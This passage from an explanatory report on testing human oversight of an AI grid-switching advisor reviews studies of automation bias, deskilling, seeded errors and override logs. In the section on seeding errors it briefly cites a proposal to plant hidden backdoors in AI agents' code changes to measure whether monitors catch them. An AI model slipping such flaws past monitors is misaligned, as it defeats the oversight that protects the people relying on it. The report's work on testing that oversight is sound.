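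Each screener saw 534 images in the main test. The detector marked 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms, which is realistic for current machines. The three groups differed only in where the wrong alarms fell. For one group, they all fell on bags with nothing prohibited inside. For another, they all fell on bags that contained a gun or a knife, but the frame was around a different part of the bag. The third group had half of each.

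Screeners missed more knives when the detector marked the wrong part of the bag. The researchers had expected the effect to be larger for knives than for guns, because knives are harder to see. The detector's red frame draws the eye, and a screener who finds nothing inside it may think the whole bag has been checked. In an earlier experiment by Goh and colleagues, students looking for knives missed most of them when the computer marked the wrong place. The newer result is more worrying for anyone who relies on trained staff, because these screeners were certified professionals.

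The researchers had also warned the screeners that a frame could appear on a bag with a gun or knife elsewhere in it, and each screener had first practised on 66 images with feedback, using a detector with the same faults. This preparation didn't remove the problem, though the experiment can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

For the power company, the equivalent is an operator who studies a recommendation about line 12 while a transformer overheats elsewhere in the network. Testers who scored only the response to the recommendation would record a success. They could instead stage the transformer fault in several runs, half with a recommendation about line 12 on the screen and half without, and compare how long operators take to notice the fault.

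Before the analysis, Huegli and colleagues excluded six screeners who hadn't finished and seven whose detection rates were unusually low. Removing outliers is normal when researchers want to compare conditions, but it would be a mistake in a safety test. The seven presumably still work at the airport, and a company estimating how often its own staff miss a failure has to include such people.

### Whether wrong advice is worse than none

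Results vary between experiments. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma*, 45 trainee and expert ophthalmologists graded 120 photographs of the eye as showing no, mild, moderate or severe glaucoma. At least a week later, they graded the photographs again with an AI system's judgements, 30% of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Even specialists found it hard to choose among the four grades.

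The table compares their share of correct answers with the shares for the medical students who read chest X-rays in Lyell and colleagues' study and the engineering students who diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system in Manzey and colleagues' study.

| Experiment | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 34 medical students | 60% | 81% | 49% |
| Glaucoma, 45 ophthalmologists | 48% | 64% | 48% |
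| Life-support faults, 56 engineering students | 93% | about 100% | 57% |

Wrong advice seems to have done the ophthalmologists no harm on average, but the two 48% figures cover different sets of photographs. The unaided figure covers all 120, while the other covers only the 30% that came with wrong advice. If those were easier than the rest, the advice may have done harm that the averages don't show. The ophthalmologists had also seen the photographs before.

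Wrong advice hurt the trainees more than the experts, so expertise may offer some protection. But in the heart-sound experiment, professional experience made no difference.

The life-support experiment has the cleanest comparison, because everyone faced the same fault. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed it correctly, so the fault wasn't especially hard. The other 42 students had an aid that had been right 18 times in a row. It misdiagnosed this fault, and 18 of the 42 (43%) accepted its diagnosis.

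An organisation could look at the same experiment and reasonably decide to install the aid. Over the main part of the session, students without it were right about 91% of the time. Students with it were right almost always when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. If w is the share of wrong diagnoses, the aid improves overall accuracy as long as

(1 − w) × 1.00 + w × 0.57 > 0.91

which holds until about one diagnosis in five is wrong. Few organisations would keep a tool that bad. Average accuracy will therefore nearly always favour installing the tool, but it counts every error as equally serious, which an organisation worried about blackouts shouldn't do.

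### Whether more automation makes failures worse

The power company could buy a tool that does less, such as only predicting the flows, or more, such as carrying out each action unless the operator objects. Researchers call how much a system does its degree of automation. It rises as the system takes on later stages of the work, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out an action, and as it leaves the person less to do at each stage.

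Manzey and colleagues gave three groups of 14 students aids with different degrees of automation. The first aid only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the student approved. When the aids were right, students with the most automated one ordered the correct repair about 21 seconds after the alarm, compared with 28 seconds for the other two groups. Similar numbers of students accepted a wrong diagnosis: 6 with the first aid, 7 with the second and 5 with the third. When the researchers took the aids away, students who had used the most automated one controlled the oxygen supply slightly worse than at the start, while the other groups had improved.

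A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues suggests a trade-off. Higher degrees of automation were associated with better performance and less work in routine conditions, but with worse performance and poorer awareness of the situation when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average correlation between degree of automation and performance was +0.51 in routine work and −0.34 when people had to take over after a breakdown.

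They attribute this to people keeping track of what is going on when they choose actions themselves. The losses were greatest when automation went from helping people assess a situation to choosing the action for them. The power company's tool is past that point, because it recommends which power line to open.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect in a full-scale nuclear simulator and didn't find it. Licensed crews tested the reactor's pressure-relief valves using a computerised procedure system that ranged from fully manual to highly automated. During each scenario one valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to isolate it. More automation didn't significantly affect how the crews handled the failure or how heavy they found the workload. Their awareness of the situation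 improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to complex work. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis had used students.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, agreed that more studies of real operators were necessary, but raised five objections to this one:

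- The valve failed, not the procedure system. A system that keeps working might well help people deal with a fault in the plant.
- The measure of awareness asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop, and the study gave these ratings little weight.
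- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test a trade-off between routine work and failures.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion and continued to caution designers that evidence from complex work was lacking. When they added data from two more scenarios, they still found no significant effect on the crews' speed or performance. They defended the measure of awareness by arguing that the valve failure lasted the whole scenario, so operators were rating events they had been dealing with. They were also wary of the operators' complaints, which could have come from unfamiliarity with a new system.

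The objection about the valve matters most to the power company, but it is weaker than it looks. The procedure system couldn't continue once the valve had stuck, and many real failures also happen when automation meets a condition it can't handle. On the grid, the equivalent would be the tool stopping and displaying an error. The nuclear crews never faced a confidently wrong recommendation, which is a different kind of failure.

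The crews also met a stuck valve in every scenario, so after the first they could hardly have been surprised by another. If more automation mainly harms people who aren't expecting a failure, this design would have trouble detecting that harm.

The trade-off is therefore well supported for students doing laboratory tasks but unsettled for professionals in realistic simulators. The power company can't tell from either body of work whether its own operators would do better with a tool that only predicted flows. It could test this by giving each version to half of them, but with 15 operators in each group it would reliably detect only a large difference. If each operator faced one failure, and operators missed 20% of failures with one version and 40% with the other, the company would expect three misses in one group and six in the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

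### Why warnings and checks often fail

Telling people to check is the easiest remedy, but there is little evidence that it works alone. Manzey and colleagues told all their students who had an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The students mostly complied, opening more than 90% of the readings they needed across the session. Yet 18 of 42 accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading that would have shown it was wrong.

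The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed a discrepancy and tried to explain it. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual, and many seem to have opened the readings without taking them in, like several of Reichenbach and colleagues' participants.

This makes it less surprising that a prompt to "verify" each instruction made no difference in Skitka's flying experiment. It also counts against the common design in which software makes operators tick a box or open a chart before accepting a recommendation. Operators would have to look at the reading to answer a prompt such as "What percentage of its limit is line 14 carrying?" However, these experiments didn't test that kind of prompt, which wouldn't help if the meter were stuck.

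People also tend to skip steps when checks are harder. Students completed nearly 98% of the necessary steps when they could confirm a diagnosis by opening two readings, but 91% when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart. In the harder case, the students with the most automated aid skipped the most steps. The power company should look for checks that take seconds, and spend money on instruments or displays where no such check exists.

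Letting people experience a failure in training is the best-supported remedy that relies on the operator, although it may protect them only against that kind of failure.

The alternative is to rely on the operator less. Huegli and colleagues suggest that airports consider sending every bag that the explosives detector marks straight to a second inspection, so that the first screener no longer decides whether the alarm is right. Current machines wrongly mark 6% to 20% of harmless bags, so staff would have to search 60 to 200 of every 1,000. Clearer instructions would add less work, but the screeners in the experiment already had fairly clear ones.

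Schlicker and colleagues propose giving hospitals and software suppliers a share of the work of monitoring the software. A doctor sees one patient at a time, while the supplier can watch thousands of results and notice when the software starts finding fewer heart murmurs than usual. The power company can do better with an interlock that calculates the flows and blocks any recommendation that would overload a line. But if the interlock takes its readings from the same stuck meter as the tool, it will let the harmful recommendation through.

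## Repeating the test once the system is in use

A pass in the simulator goes out of date when the supplier retrains the model or when the grid or the operators change. If a tenth of the operators leave each year, about 19 of the 70 will be new after three years, and most of the newcomers will have learned the job with the tool already in use. Those who stay are likely to trust the tool more and to lose practice at choosing switching actions themselves.

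### Whether manual skill fades

An operator who rejects a bad recommendation still has to relieve the overloaded line without help, and may fail if they have lost the skill to do it. The best-known evidence of skill loss with an AI tool comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

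Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without it, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648). This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

This was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload could explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible cause.

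Another figure from the Polish centres also calls for caution. In the later months, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients *with* the software on, which is less than they had found before they had it. Perhaps they had lost so much skill that the software couldn't make up for it, but it is at least as likely that something else lowered both rates. (The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be chance.)

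Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a similar tool. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the tool | After |
|---|---|---|---|
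| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards. For the experienced doctors, though, the data are still consistent with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore wear off after people stop using the tool. That would be of little help to the power company, whose operators use the tool every day and might have to work without it at a few minutes' notice.

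Ideally the company would have asked its operators to relieve 20 simulated overloads by hand before it installed the tool, and repeated the exercise every year. It can no longer get that baseline, but if it starts now, it can still detect any further decline in the operators' performance.

### Artificial threats in airport X-ray images

A seeded error is a known error placed in an operator's normal work to measure whether the operator catches it. Airports do this with threat image projection, which many countries require. As screeners work, the X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The software must choose a position and angle for the item and match its colours to the rest of the picture.

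The screener gets feedback straight away. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes one message that appears if the screener detects the artificial item and another that appears if they don't detect it within a set time. The system also displays a message if the screener raises an alarm when there is no artificial item, since the bag might then contain a real weapon.

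The machine records each screener's hit rate, which is the share of artificial items the screener finds. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport.

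Seeding can also improve detection, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports with threat image projection detected more threats than airports without it. The researchers tested the idea on students who searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in a tenth of the ordinary searches. The researchers then mixed in extra searches that always contained a target, and one letter was the target in four fifths of these. In the ordinary searches, students' detection of that letter rose from 71% to 79%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 67% to 70%, which could be chance. In another experiment, all the extra searches contained the same letter, and detection of the other letter didn't improve.

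Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers had added most often but didn't inspect more of the display, which may explain the result. If every seeded error on the grid were a recommendation to open the wrong line, operators might become good at catching those and no better at noticing that the tool had recommended nothing. The finding is a good reason to vary the errors, although letters on a screen are far simpler than a power grid and Becker and colleagues leave open how far it extends to realistic tasks.

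The artificial items can also look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's images, and the screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were placed where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had added the item to loose belongings in a tray, compared with 8% when it had added the item to a bag.

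Unrealistic items are probably easier to find, so the hit rate is likely to overstate how well screeners find real weapons. If screeners caught every one of the 34% of items that were unrealistic, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones, since (0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66 ≈ 0.82. The scores are better for comparing screeners, because those who do well on artificial items also tend to do well in certification tests.

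Using more bags and fewer trays would make the images more realistic. But Riz à Porta and colleagues advise against leaving trays out altogether, because screeners might then stop paying attention to them.

### Seeding errors in other kinds of work

The method is spreading to the review of AI output. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, in the work of their AI agents and measure the share that neither the monitoring software nor the staff catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

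On a power grid, a seeded recommendation could cause the very harm the company is trying to prevent. The company would need at least these safeguards:

- The control software marks each seeded recommendation in a way the operator can't see, and blocks any command that would carry it out, even if the operator types the command by hand. Engineers test the block on a copy of the system first.
- The software withdraws the recommendation as soon as the operator accepts or rejects it, or after two minutes without a response, and explains what was wrong with it. None may remain on the screen at a change of shift or enter the data for retraining the model.
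- Operators know that the company seeds errors, roughly how often, and what it does with the results. They don't know when.
- The software seeds nothing while any line is close to its limit, and the shift supervisor can stop the practice at any time.

These rules restrict what the company can learn. A seeded recommendation disappears once the operator accepts it, so the operator cannot notice a rising flow and reverse the action. The catch rate therefore measures only the initial decision and will probably be lower than the success rate over the full 10 minutes. The company also cannot imitate a stuck meter in live work, because it would have to show operators false readings of the real grid.

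The most serious objection is that the test itself could cause harm. Even if the block works perfectly, an operator may spend two minutes on an invented problem while a real one develops elsewhere. If the engineers can't completely separate seeded recommendations from real commands, the company should keep the seeded recommendations in the simulator. Operators may also come to expect protection from real errors, because the software withdraws each seeded error they accept before it does any harm. The feedback should remind them that nothing would have stopped a real error.

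The objection about deception is weaker if the operators have agreed to the practice in advance. Airport screeners, for example, know that some of the weapons they see are artificial. But operators may still feel that their employer is trying to trap them, particularly if a missed error could affect their careers. The tool makes about 7,300 recommendations a year, so seeding one error per 100 recommendations gives 73 errors a year, or about one per operator. That is too few to judge individuals, so the company should report only the total.

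Operators might also lose trust in the tool and start rejecting sound advice. The company can check its logs for this and seed errors less often if it happens.

Seeding failures also reduces the number of operators who have never faced one. After a year or two, few will be left, so it will be hard to test how an unprepared operator would respond.

### Drills, simulator sessions and logs

Seeded errors can't replace the other ways of checking on operators, each of which covers something different.

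| Method | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced drill | Whether a real shift can run the grid when the tool stops | Can't safely include a harmful action |
| Simulator session | The whole intervention, including recovery from a harmful action | Operators expect trouble |
| Override log | Every real decision, at almost no cost | Doesn't show whether the decisions were right |
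| Seeded errors | Whether operators reject bad advice during normal work | Ends at the first decision |

The company could run a drill by switching off the tool without warning on a quiet afternoon, with a second operator standing by. This is the most direct test of manual skill under real conditions, and it might reveal that nobody remembers which substation to phone. It doesn't test whether operators would notice bad advice, because they can easily see that the tool is off.

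Periodic simulator sessions are the only safe way to stage a stuck meter or a line that is about to disconnect.

Auditors often start with the override log, which records how often operators reject the tool's recommendations. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that such agreement may reflect justified trust, but says it also raises doubts about whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. The percentage alone can't show whether they were. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends examining the quality of overrides, how often staff refer cases upwards, what near misses they report, and whether reviewers could actually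 change the outcome.

### What a falling override rate means

Suppose operators reject 98 of every 1,000 recommendations in the tool's first year and only 49 two years later. The tool may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking. In the table, a "poor" recommendation is one a careful engineer would reject, though most would only be inefficient.

| Per 1,000 real recommendations | First year | Later, if the tool improved | Later, if operators check less |
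|---|---|---|---|
| Poor recommendations | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| Poor ones rejected | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| Sound ones rejected | 18 | 19 | 9 |
| Total overrides | 98 | 49 | 49 |
| Poor ones accepted | 20 | 7 | 60 |
| **Seeded errors caught, out of 73 a year** | **58** | **58** | **29** |

The log looks the same in both later cases, although operators accept 7 poor recommendations per 1,000 in one and 60 in the other. Seeded errors distinguish the two cases because the company sets the number of errors. If operators still catch 58 of the 73 seeded errors, they are as alert as before, and the tool has probably improved. If they catch only 29, they are checking less.

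With 73 seeded errors, the company can detect only a large change in the catch rate. A fall from 58 caught to 52 could easily be chance. The comparison also requires the seeded errors to be about as hard to spot as real ones, and equally hard from year to year. If operators learn to recognise the seeded errors, the catch rate will stay high while real errors get through.

A power company can also run a check that many organisations can't. Its engineers can recalculate the flows for a sample of accepted recommendations and count how many were poor. This would show whether the number was closer to 7 or 60, but harmful recommendations may be so rare that the sample contains none. Somebody outside the control room needs to do this work. Gaube and colleagues call it systemic oversight, as distinct from the real-time oversight of single decisions.

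### When to test the grid operators again

The company's first result, 24 successes in 30, was below its own criterion of 27, so it has to fix the weakness and pass a new trial before a retest schedule is useful. If that trial uses 30 of the 35 operators it kept in reserve, nearly all its operators will have experienced a staged failure. Later full trials will mostly test people who have already faced one, so the company should report newcomers' results separately.

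An organization using the system can't run a full trial after every small change. A short check could combine the 40-question prediction test with one simulated failure for each of 10 operators. If three or more operators miss the failure, a full trial follows. Operators who stop 90% of failures would trigger a full trial by chance about 7% of the time, while operators whose rate had fallen to 60% would trigger one about 83% of the time.

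| What has changed | Response |
|---|---|
| The retrained model makes harmful recommendations of a new kind, or with different warning signs | Full trial before release |
| The tool starts carrying out actions unless the operator objects | Full trial before release |
| Fewer people are on duty, or operators have less time to respond | Full trial before the change |
| Operators catch far fewer seeded errors than last year, such as 44 instead of 58 | Full trial |
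| The model is retrained, but a comparison on the engineers' test situations finds no new kind of error | Short check |
| A new power station or line changes the flows | New search for errors, then a short check |
| A fifth of the operators are new since the last test | Short check, mainly of the newcomers |
| The override rate has halved or doubled | Short check and recalculation of accepted recommendations |
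| Six months have passed without any of these | Short check and a drill with the tool switched off |

The thresholds are matters of judgement, and a company whose tool could do more damage should set them lower. Like the pass criteria, they should be written down before anyone needs them.

The company should stop relying on its operators if a full trial yields fewer than 27 successes in 30, if operators can't override the tool (for example, because an update removed their permissions), or if a real harmful recommendation gets past an operator. A single miss is compatible with a 90% success rate, so in the last case the company stops as a precaution while investigators find out at which stage the operator failed.

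During a suspension, something other than the operator's vigilance has to prevent the harm. The company could add an interlock with its own meters, have a second engineer work out each action without seeing the tool's answer, or limit the tool to actions that can't overload a line. It could also switch the tool off, but only if the last drill showed that its operators can still run the grid by hand.
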